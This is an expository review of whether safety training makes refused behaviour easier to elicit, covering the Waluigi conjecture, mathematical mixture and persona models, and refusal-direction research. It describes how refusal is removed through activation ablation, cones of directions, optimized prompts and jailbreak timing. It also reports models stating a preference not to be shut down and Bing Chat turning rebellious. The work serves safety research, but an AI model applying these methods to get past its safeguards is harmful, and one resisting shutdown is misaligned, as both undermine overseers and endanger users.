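# Does training a language model against a behavior make that behavior easier to elicit?

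## The question and the three claims inside it

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse or avoid certain behaviors, such as giving instructions for a crime, deceiving its user or acting with malice. Developers apply it late, after the model has learned most of what it can do from ordinary text. Commercial chatbots with this training turn down most harmful requests, but the training also fails regularly. People find wordings that get past it, and researchers who can modify a model directly often need only a small change to bring the refused behavior back.

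Some researchers suspect that the training itself is part of the cause. They think a model that has learned to avoid a behavior has also acquired a compact internal switch between avoiding it and doing it, which a small push can flip. The best-known form of this idea is the "Waluigi effect", which the 2023 online essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* tried to explain. If they are right, training a model against a behavior could make that behavior easier to elicit than it was before. The rival explanation is that the behavior was always easy to elicit, and safety training added only a weak barrier.

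### How a model gets its behavior

A language model is a large network whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model, which has not yet had any safety training, continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with fragments of web text about an executive order, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

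That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue next-token training on example conversations where an assistant responds well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences as a single score, and an optimizer shifts the main model toward answers that score highly. Many developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the main model on the pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. Safety training uses the same methods. The example conversations include refusals of harmful requests, and the preference data ranks refusals above harmful answers.

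All of this is small compared with pretraining. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, list the training stages for Olmo 3 7B, an open model. It was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens of text. The chat version was then fine-tuned twice, on a little over two million examples each time, and trained on about 260,000 preference pairs.

Proportions like these fit the view that later training mostly brings out abilities that pretraining already built. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) surveys experiments suggesting that what a model represents after pretraining largely carries over into the finished version, and that fine-tuning tends to strengthen existing mechanisms more than it creates new ones. Lambert accepts the view for light training recipes but expects it to fail for the newest models, whose developers devote a growing share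 of their computing power to reinforcement learning. Where the view holds, a model that refuses to explain something still has the explanation in its weights, so it is unsurprising that a small intervention gets it out.

### Activations, directions and interventions

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the activation at that layer and position. It can depend on earlier positions but not later ones. The model picks its next token from the last layer's activation at the last position.

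Many properties of a text vary along a direction, meaning a line in the space of possible activations. The standard way to find one, as *HARC* (2026) describes, is to average the activations over two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one average from the other. For example, subtracting the average for rude letters from the average for polite ones, then scaling the result to length 1, gives a politeness direction *v*. For any activation *h*, the dot product *v·h* is a politeness score. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, turning *h* into *h + αv*, to push the model's behavior one way. Ablation removes the component of *h* along *v*, leaving *h − (v·h)v*, to test what behavior depends on it.

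*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses a direction for harmfulness in the model's activations in two ways. Reading the direction gives a score that shows whether the information is present, while adding or removing the direction shows whether the model's refusals depend on it. These tests can give different results because information can be present without affecting the answer.

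Other experiments change the weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, which takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. This method freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that is added to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 is the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, so researchers train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

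A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse. It requires no access to the model's internals.

### Three claims

The suspicion about safety training contains three separate claims, and evidence for one often passes for evidence for another.

- Cheap reversal: a small effort can undo safety training. A thorough search that turned up only expensive ways of undoing it would count against this claim.
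- Lowered cost: the behavior takes less effort to bring out after training against it than before. This fails if the same model without safety training gives up the behavior for the same effort or less.
- Created representation: safety training itself builds the internal feature through which the behavior is controlled. Finding that feature in the model before safety training, with the same effect on behavior, would rule it out.

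Training against a behavior can be easy to reverse without having made the behavior easier to elicit. Suppose a thief can get into an unlocked garden shed in a second. If the owner fits a poor padlock that the thief can open in a minute, the padlock is easy to defeat, but getting in takes sixty times as long as it did without one.

Suppose instead that the door had rusted shut and took ten minutes to force. The owner hires a locksmith, who oils the hinges and fits the same padlock. Entry now takes one minute because of the oil, though a careless observer might blame the padlock. The same difficulty arises with language models, because training that teaches a model to refuse usually comes with training that makes it better at following instructions of every kind. The claim about created representation is a separate one. It corresponds to asking whether the locksmith brought the padlock or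 found it already on the door, which doesn't tell us whether the padlock changed the entry time.

Tests of commercial systems show that reversal is still possible but takes increasing effort. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also records a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse, between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. These figures do not refute the claim that training against a behavior makes it easier to elicit, because both models had safeguards, which can include filters outside the model, and nobody timed the testers on a version without any.

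### Elicitation cost

How easy a behavior is to elicit depends on the least effort needed to bring it out of a model. Experiments measure that effort as prompt length, the number of examples or training steps, or the size of an internal change, such as the strength of steering or the number of weights altered. These measures can disagree. Safety training might mean that an attacker needs a longer prompt but less retraining, so anyone who claims that it makes a behavior easier to elicit has to say which measure they mean. Every experiment gives only an upper limit on the least effort needed, because someone may later find a better attack.

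A small intervention that defeats safety training is not in itself a sign that the training created a switch, because small interventions also have large effects on models without safety training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the base version of Olmo 3 7B, given 200 unsafe requests, responded harmfully 42.4% of the time with one short cue and 0.2% of the time with another that was almost identical. Small interventions can also bring out abilities that no one has trained a model to hide. *Bits That Count* reports that a single training example can sometimes unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance on ordinary tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a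 pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

Comparing costs across experiments is awkward, since one training step at a high learning rate moves the weights further than several at a low one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a common unit, the bit. Their method trains a model on examples one at a time. Before each update it records the loss on the coming example, which is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's current predictions. It then subtracts the average loss of the finished model on fresh examples, and adds up the differences:

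EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

Here ℓ is the loss, θᵢ₋₁ the weights before example *i*, *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* the question and its answer, and θ* the final weights. If the excess is 8 bits on the first example, 2 on the second and 0 afterwards, training has put 10 bits of useful information into the model. Bringing out an ability the model already has should take few bits, while teaching it a new one should take many, even though a model that has the ability and one that lacks it may both fail every question before training.

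Measured success also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and how good the model's answer must be. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 5% per attempt, the probability passes 99%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) therefore calls for reporting success rates at several numbers of attempts instead of a single rate, and warns that these rates will follow a different curve if the attempts are near-duplicates or adaptive. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tested attacks on models that refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and found that attacks that got past the refusal also made the answers less useful. An attack can therefore make a model willing to answer without eliciting its full ability.

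Some evaluators prefer to measure how difficult a behavior is to elicit in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend on queries to find a reusable jailbreak. This works for comparing products, but the amount depends on the provider's prices, so it is a poor measure of what safety training changed inside the model.

### Choosing the comparison model

The claim that training against a behavior makes it easier to elicit needs a baseline, and the base model is a poor one. A base model may fail to produce harmful instructions because it drifts off the subject, as Llama did with the president. Any later improvement in following requests would then look like an effect of training against the behavior.

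The better baseline is a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same base model on 20,000 general instructions, either alone or with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples added. The model trained without safety examples was the most willing to follow malicious instructions. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the data, made responses substantially safer, but adding more led the model to refuse harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. In their main tests, the researchers scored answers to unsafe requests but did not look for the easiest attack on each model. To test whether safety training makes harmful behavior easier to elicit, one could measure how much effort it takes to get harmful answers from each of these seven models. If the claim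 is right, some amount of safety data should reduce that effort below the level for the model trained without any.

Developers keep helpful-only models. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists prompting one among the common ways to find out what dangerous tasks a system could perform. Outside researchers have less access, and *The Jailbreak Tax* ends with a request that leading developers provide unaligned versions of their models for research.

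Even a baseline with no deliberate safety training needs measuring. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In a later check, reported in its discussion, the older base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of the harmful requests. Part of the difference between Pythia and the newer base models may come from newer pretraining text, which can contain chatbot conversations that include refusals. If a base model has already learned some refusal from pretraining, comparing it before and after safety training will miss that earlier effect.

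### Refusing a request and carrying it out

A model needs some internal basis for declining a request and some basis for writing the harmful answer. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating these as the same thing. Recognizing that a request is harmful is separate from both. *HARC* describes separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which researchers find at different positions in the prompt.

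Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, separated refusing harmful requests from producing harmful answers by deleting weights. They scored each weight by its contribution to harmful answers and set to zero those that mattered for such answers but little for ordinary tasks. Deleting between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, and the models could still recognize harmful requests, refuse them and explain the danger. Deleting the weights behind refusal impaired refusal but left the models able to produce harmful answers. They conclude that refusal blocks an ability that safety training leaves in place.

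If safety training only adds a mechanism that blocks a behavior, it cannot make that behavior easier to elicit than it was before training, because eliciting it would take the original effort plus the effort of disabling the mechanism. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a mechanism, a single direction that controls refusal, in each of 13 open chat models. This supports the claim that safety training is easy to undo, but not the claim that it makes the behavior easier to elicit than before. For the second claim to be true, safety training would have to change the underlying behavior, or add a mechanism that can also promote harm, so that pushing it past neutral makes the model more harmful than it would have been without the training.

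Orgad and colleagues have evidence of a change beyond refusal. The weights for harmful answers were easier to separate from those for ordinary abilities in safety-trained models than in their base versions. Across checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a separation that did not depend on refusal appeared at the preference-training stage. But they measured how easily the behavior could be removed, not how easily it could be elicited, and they note that only a controlled experiment could distinguish the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general. "The forbidden behavior" also covers different kinds of misconduct, and a result about one may not carry over to another. For example, deleting the weights for harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

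## The Waluigi conjecture and its mathematical versions

In a March 2023 essay on the Waluigi effect, Cleo Nardo conjectured that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. This is a version of the claim that a behavior takes less effort to elicit after a model is trained against it. The effect is named after a Nintendo character, the scheming counterpart of the hero Luigi. A "luigi" is a character who has the property the developers want, and a "waluigi" is one who only pretends to have it. Nardo supported the conjecture mainly with arguments about the text that models learn from.

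### Why the opposite might be close at hand

A model that predicts text well has to predict many kinds of writers and characters. Nardo describes its prediction of the next word as a weighted average of what each of them would write, with the weights shifting toward those that better fit the text so far. Suppose the developers describe their chatbot, Bob, as a fierce opponent of croissants. Someone who read that description on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and lives in a country that bans them. A good predictor of text would therefore give some weight to both the Bob who opposes croissants and the Bob who secretly loves them.

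One argument for the conjecture is that rules tend to appear in text near violations of them. If a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, its users have probably been discussing pink elephants. A model that has learned this pattern may apply it to rules it has never seen. A similar argument is that stories pair heroes with villains, so a description of a hero makes a villain more likely to appear.

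Nardo's remaining argument is that describing a character takes a lot of information, but reversing the character's values takes little. Nardo measures this information as −log₂ of the probability the model gives the character, so a villain with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits to specify. If the developers have already specified the matching hero, the villain might have a probability of one in eight, and specifying it would take only 3 more bits.

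Those 3 bits don't include the bits needed to get past the safety training. If that takes 10 bits, eliciting the villain takes 13 bits instead of 20 and the conjecture holds. If it takes 25, the total is 28 and the conjecture fails. The possible saving is also small for simple traits. A pretrained model has already been trained on many examples of rudeness, so eliciting it might take only 4 bits before any safety training, and no shortcut can save more than that. The argument therefore works best for elaborate characters, which a model doesn't need in order to answer a dangerous question.

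The arguments from rules and stories have a different weakness, because they describe what a model would infer from reading a rule, while safety training also shows the model thousands of conversations in which the assistant follows the rule. One commenter on the essay expected the effect to fade as models trained on more conversations with well-behaved assistants, because they would learn to treat these as a separate kind of text without the usual plot twists. Stories about misbehaving chatbots also enter the training data, and they would counteract this.

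"Exact opposite" is also hard to define. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist preacher or an atheist, and a chatbot that answers every question with the same word has no obvious opposite. Anyone testing the conjecture has to specify the unwanted behavior in advance, or almost any failure will count as evidence for it.

### Does a long conversation end with the bad character?

Nardo also argued that the waluigi is an absorbing state, meaning that a conversation can fall into it but cannot get out. A waluigi who is pretending behaves just like a luigi, so polite answers never rule out the waluigi, but a rude answer rules out the luigi, who is always polite. If Nardo is right, a long enough conversation would always end with the waluigi.

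Commenters replied with a calculation. Suppose the good character always outputs A, the bad character outputs A or B with equal probability, and the model starts by giving each character a probability of 50%. The good character is twice as likely to produce an A, so by Bayes' rule every A doubles the odds in its favor. After *n* A's in a row the odds are 2ⁿ to 1. After ten, the bad character's probability is 1/1,025, and the chance that the next output is a B is half of that. Over an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, the bad character's starting probability. Nardo had overlooked that good behavior is evidence for the good character, although it never completely rules out the bad one.

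The claim partly holds if the model's memory is limited. A model reads only a limited amount of recent text, its context window. If the window holds ten outputs, older A's drop out of it and the bad character's probability never falls below 1/1,025. Each new output then has a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B. If the bad character outputs only B's after its first B, the model will eventually get stuck, after about 2,050 further outputs on average. But with a window of 100 outputs the average wait is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ outputs, so in this example limited memory matters only when the window is very short.

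Nardo accepted that the collapse is not inevitable and that a conversation can get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever. Another commenter pointed out that fiction also has good characters who pretend to be bad, so a rude answer does not quite rule out a luigi. Nardo thought such characters carried little weight, and added that a double agent would still reveal the forbidden information.

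### The evidence in 2023

The best-known evidence came from Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot also known as Sydney. Users published conversations in which it turned rude or rebellious. Nardo observed that it never seemed to turn polite again, as one would expect if the bad character were an absorbing state. Commenters called the examples mixed. One commenter found that ChatGPT went back to behaving well after a single harmful answer, though this was not a careful test.

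People outside Microsoft could not compare Bing Chat with a version that had less safety training, so they could not tell from its behavior what the training had done. Some speculated at the time that Microsoft had used little or no RLHF. If so, Bing Chat was an example of what happens with too little safety training, and ChatGPT, which had more and was harder to provoke, was evidence against the conjecture.

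Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that some unwanted behaviors, such as stating a preference not to be shut down, became more common as models received more RLHF. This is evidence that RLHF can have bad side effects. But they measured how often models express such views when asked, not how much effort it takes to elicit a behavior that developers have trained a model to avoid.

### How long a prompt has to be

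The commenters' calculation covers text that a model produces by itself. A user can also supply text that fits the bad character. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out how much of it is enough, using a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

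P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt, and β measures how distinguishable the two sources are. On average, each sentence written by the bad source adds at least β to the logarithm of the odds in that source's favor. With β = 1, a typical sentence multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and with β = 5 by about 148.

When α is small, the odds start at about α to 1, so the length of prompt needed to overcome them depends on log 1/α. To state the result, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) and assume that the bad source's average score is at most some negative number γ. They prove that a prompt exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and that its length in sentences is

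(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

with natural logarithms. The table gives this length for ε = 0.1 and some illustrative values of α and β.

| Weight of the bad source (α) | Distinguishability (β) | Guaranteed length in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 17.5 |
| 0.000001 | 5 | 3.5 |

Suppose safety training cuts the bad source's weight from one in ten to one in a million. If nothing else changes, the guaranteed prompt becomes almost three times as long. If training also makes the two sources five times as distinguishable, the guaranteed prompt becomes shorter than it was before training. In this example, its length stays the same if β rises by a factor of 17.5/6.0, or about 2.9.

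β might rise because a lapse is stronger evidence for the badly behaved source when the well-behaved source rarely lapses. For example, a rude sentence is weak evidence about which source is writing if the well-behaved source is sometimes rude, but it becomes strong evidence for the badly behaved source once training makes the well-behaved one almost never rude.

The framework also covers some common defenses. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, lengthens the guaranteed prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals have the same effect, just as each A favored the good character in the commenters' example. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best-behaved one helps less, adding only (log *n*)/β sentences, or 0.9 of a sentence with 100 answers and β = 5.

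Splitting the model into two sources assumes little, because any probability distribution can be split that way. The theorem's stronger assumptions are that the bad source stays bad after every possible prompt and that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues show that β can shrink slowly with length without changing the basic conclusion. The theorem also doesn't apply if training removes the bad source completely (α = 0).

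Where the assumptions hold, the theorem supports the claim that training is easy to reverse, since a fairly short prompt can elicit even a very unlikely behavior. It does not show whether training shortened the prompt needed. The formula gives only an upper limit on that length, so the length actually needed may have risen after training even if the limit fell.

### The fivefold difference in distinguishability

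Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for the pretrained and RLHF-trained chat versions of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so they fine-tuned a model on statements showing an unwanted behavior and used it as a stand-in for the bad source. They then had the stand-in write prompts of increasing length and measured how quickly the original model's output came to resemble the stand-in's. They did this for two behaviors, being disagreeable and opposing immigration.

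For the chat model and disagreeableness, the turning point from the fitted curve, (log 1/α)/β, was about three sentences, close to the length at which the model's answers changed. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

For both behaviors, β was between 1 and 2 in the pretrained model, about a fifth of its value in the chat model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that RLHF may make bad behavior less likely but more distinguishable, so prompts could elicit it more easily. They leave this as an open conjecture.

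A more direct comparison in the same experiments suggests the opposite. After one sentence of prompt, the pretrained model was giving bad answers, while the chat model gave only good ones. By this measure, the behavior was harder to elicit after training. The pretrained model's answers changed gradually, while the chat model's stayed good for longer and then changed quickly. A higher β fits this sharper change, but doesn't imply that the change happens earlier.

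The fivefold difference is also a rough estimate. The stand-in is not a real component of either model, and the prompts for the two models had different formats because the chat format means nothing to a pretrained model. The curves averaged ten sampled prompts, and the researchers classified each answer by hand, using only its first sentence. Both behaviors are expressed attitudes, so the result may not apply to refusing dangerous requests. The pretrained model's other answers were mostly irrelevant to the prompt, so a helpful-only version of Llama 2 would have been a fairer baseline.

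Later work supports the general Bayesian approach. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) suppressed a behavior with supervised fine-tuning or DPO, then tried to bring it back with examples in the prompt. Their law accurately predicted when the behavior would return. It has separate terms for the behavior's prior probability and for how efficiently the model learns from examples, so it could show whether training changes only the prior or also the speed of learning, the distinction that matters here. Measuring the total effort needed to jailbreak a model is a more direct test of whether training raises or lowers that effort.

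### When a good persona gains weight

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a kind of Waluigi effect from different mathematics. They also describe a model as a combination of personas, each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next token. But they multiply the distributions where Wolf and colleagues add them:

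P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^wₙ

The weights *w* sum to 1. Each persona has a profile *v*, which records how far its log-probability for each outcome lies above or below its own average. The inner product of two profiles, ⟨v₁, v₂⟩, is positive if the two personas tend to favor the same outcomes and negative if they favor opposite ones. The length of a profile, ‖v‖, measures how strong the persona's preferences are.

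Now suppose developers raise the weight of a good persona, H, by δ, while the model's overall behavior changes by no more than ε. Left alone, the good persona's extra weight would shift the overall behavior by about δ‖v_H‖. If that is more than ε, something has to cancel part of the shift, and an opposed persona can do so by gaining weight as well. Lee and colleagues call this result Waluigi emergence. If there is only one opposed persona, W, and no persona that sides with H loses weight, then W has to gain at least

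(δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖) / |⟨v_W, v_H⟩|

leaving out a small error term. For example, take a good persona with a profile of length 1 and raise its weight by 0.2. Let ε be 0.05 and the inner product with the opposed persona −0.8. The opposed persona then has to gain at least (0.2 − 0.05)/0.8, or about 0.19. If ε is 0.3 instead, the formula gives a negative number and the opposed persona doesn't have to gain anything. The overall behavior now has room to absorb the whole change.

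The weights must sum to 1, so in the first case other personas must lose about 0.39 in total. Lee and colleagues word the special case incorrectly, because they do not allow any persona whose inner product with H is positive or zero to lose weight. Only the opposed persona could then lose weight, which would add to the shift instead of canceling it, so no model could meet all the conditions. Their general inequality avoids this problem because it allows neutral personas (those with an inner product of zero) to lose weight without affecting the bound.

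The general inequality also allows H to gain without the opposed persona gaining anything. Suppose the model has another friendly persona whose inner product with H is 0.75. If H gains 0.2 and this persona loses 0.2, the loss cancels 0.15 of the shift, leaving the 0.05 that the limit allows. Training that turned a generally helpful persona into a more careful one might look like this. The theorem therefore requires a waluigi to grow only when other friendly personas do not shrink enough to offset H's gain.

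### Is safety training a small change?

The result also depends on ε being small. Lee and colleagues give a practical reason to expect this, which is that developers often add a penalty during fine-tuning to discourage the model from drifting from its earlier version. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They show that, for small changes, keeping the KL divergence below a limit B is nearly the same as keeping ε below √(2B). In the example above, the opposed persona is forced to grow only if ε < 0.2, which corresponds to B < 0.02.

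Safety training probably exceeds that limit on the very requests it is meant to affect. Moving a single model from the base models' refusal rate in *Base LLMs refuse too* (48%) to the chat models' rate (90%) implies a KL divergence of at least

0.9 log(0.90/0.48) + 0.1 log(0.10/0.52) ≈ 0.40

This is 20 times the limit in the example. The change may be small enough on harmless requests, where developers want the model to stay as it was, but the theorem would then apply to cases that safety training was not trying to change. A penalty also lets the model drift further whenever the reward for doing so outweighs it, so it isn't a strict limit.

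Lee and colleagues have a more theoretical reason for assuming small changes. They prove that if every persona in a pool does better, by its own standards, than it would alone, this remains true under sufficiently small changes to the pool. The proof doesn't establish how small the changes must be, and ordinary fine-tuning has no step designed to preserve the property.

Even where the premise holds, an opposed persona that has gained weight is not necessarily easier to elicit. The theorem holds the model's overall behavior nearly fixed and covers a single step of prediction. It does not establish how much prompting would bring out the opposed persona before or after the change. The personas' weights also depend on how one divides the model into personas. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution of the kind they study can be split into any number of different personas, so two people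 could analyze the same training run and disagree about whether a waluigi had gained weight.

### Bringing out the bad persona in order to suppress it

Lee and colleagues also argue that developers could do better by deliberately bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it, a method they call Waluigi shattering. They prove that, for the same limit ε, this can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening the good persona alone does.

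The proof is geometric. Training can move the model only along the profiles of the personas it has, and avoiding the bad outcomes may require some movement in a direction that none of those profiles covers. A new persona can supply that direction. For example, if the bad outcomes have a total probability of 10%, the ideal direction for reducing them has a length of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. If the existing personas cover a component of length 0.18, the largest possible reduction with ε = 0.05 is 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. If a new persona adds a perpendicular component of length 0.24, the covered length becomes √(0.18² + 0.24²) = 0.3, and the largest possible reduction rises to 1.5 percentage points.

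The advantage disappears if the existing personas already cover the new direction. The comparison also leaves out the effects of bringing out the bad persona. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this by training the model to produce the bad outcomes, which would itself change the model and make those outcomes more likely for a time. Real fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights, so it may not need a new persona to reach a new direction.

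Neither theorem supports the claim that safety training creates the representation behind the bad behavior. In the emergence theorem the opposed persona is already part of the model and only its weight changes, while in the shattering theorem the developers add it on purpose.

Lee and colleagues assume a finite set of outcomes and small changes, and they describe "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for parts of a probability model. These parts need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network, so the theorems cannot replace experiments that test for persona features in a model's activations.

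## The refusal direction

Researchers study refusal in the activations of real models. Most recent work extends or disputes Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses.

### Finding and testing the direction

The 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. For each one they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones:

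r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

This is the difference-in-means method. It gives a different vector at each layer and token position, so the researchers computed many candidates and kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.

They then ablated *r* at every layer and position while the model processed harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. Adding *r* at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. This might work because adding *r* at the layer and position where the researchers computed it moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one, so the later layers receive something that resembles a harmful request.

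Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, added a very similar direction to Gemma 2 9B. They chose test requests so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of the harmless ones. With the direction added, the model refused all the harmless requests.

Ablation does little damage to most other abilities. The main exception is performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating a direction they found by a different method lowered it only to 56.7, so part of the damage came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

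### What the result supports

Removing a single direction from Llama 3 8B's 4,096-dimensional activations stopped nearly all refusals without any retraining. This is strong evidence that refusal training is easy to reverse, at least for someone who can modify the model's internals.

The effort also depends on the prompt. Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights of several models and tested them on a standard set of harmful requests. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer), but to only 22.6% with its default one. For Qwen 7B the system prompt made little difference, with rates of 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it. In some models, a written instruction to behave safely can still reduce harmful answers after the refusal direction is removed.

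The experiment does not show whether training made harmful behavior easier to elicit, because all 13 models had already been through chat training and nobody measured how hard it was to get the same answers before that training.

Eliciting harmful behavior could take less effort if pushing the refusal direction past neutral made a model actively harmful. Wollschläger and colleagues subtracted refusal directions, which can push activations past zero, but they measured how many harmful requests the model then answered. A helpful-only model would answer those requests too, so a high count can't distinguish a model that has stopped refusing from one that has become malicious. Persona features, which represent types of character, are more likely to include one that makes a model malicious.

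### One direction or many?

Difference-in-means finds one direction per layer and position, so it cannot show whether other directions would also work. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others in seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They started from a random direction and adjusted it by gradient descent toward three goals: the model should answer harmful requests when the direction is ablated, refuse harmless requests when it is added, and otherwise respond to harmless requests as before.

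They then looked for whole regions of directions that met these goals. If b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular directions, the mixtures λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ with no negative coefficients form a two-dimensional cone, the quarter of the plane between them. With more directions, the cone has more dimensions. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone they trained and tested the effect of ablating each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model family, but more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose, especially in small models.

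Overlap with a single true refusal direction doesn't easily explain this. Suppose refusal depended only on the direction at the center of a five-dimensional cone. Each of the five mutually perpendicular directions at the cone's edges would have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, about 0.45, with that central direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Ablating one edge direction at one layer would remove only a fifth of the component along the central direction.

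Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also weakened in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, in which ablating either direction must leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting it and still controlled refusal, though each new one worked less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together stopped more refusals than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. Text alone can also suppress one of these directions. Prompts optimized to do so got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

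The search was biased toward the original difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated or added that direction to produce the example answers and refusals, then trained all their new directions to reproduce those examples. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

The disagreement with Arditi and colleagues is therefore narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Removing one direction can be enough to stop most refusals even if removing others would have the same effect. The cones are consistent with safety training being easy to reverse, but they are evidence against it working like a single switch. A developer who protected only one direction would leave others exposed.

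### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline harmless requests, for example when they lack the information or ability to answer, or when the request treats them as a person with a body. Joad and colleagues computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for refusals due to missing information or ability.

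Steering along these different directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The test set of 200 requests was balanced so that Gemma started with a 50% refusal rate. Adding any of the 11 directions raised that rate to at least 92% for requests it should decline and at least 93% for harmless ones. The choice of direction affected the wording of refusals more than their rate. One direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion. There were exceptions in the other models. For example, adding the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rates at 50% and 47%.

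Steering this strong makes a model refuse nearly everything, which would hide many differences between directions. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests again rose together, but the directions for non-safety refusals took effect a little more gradually.

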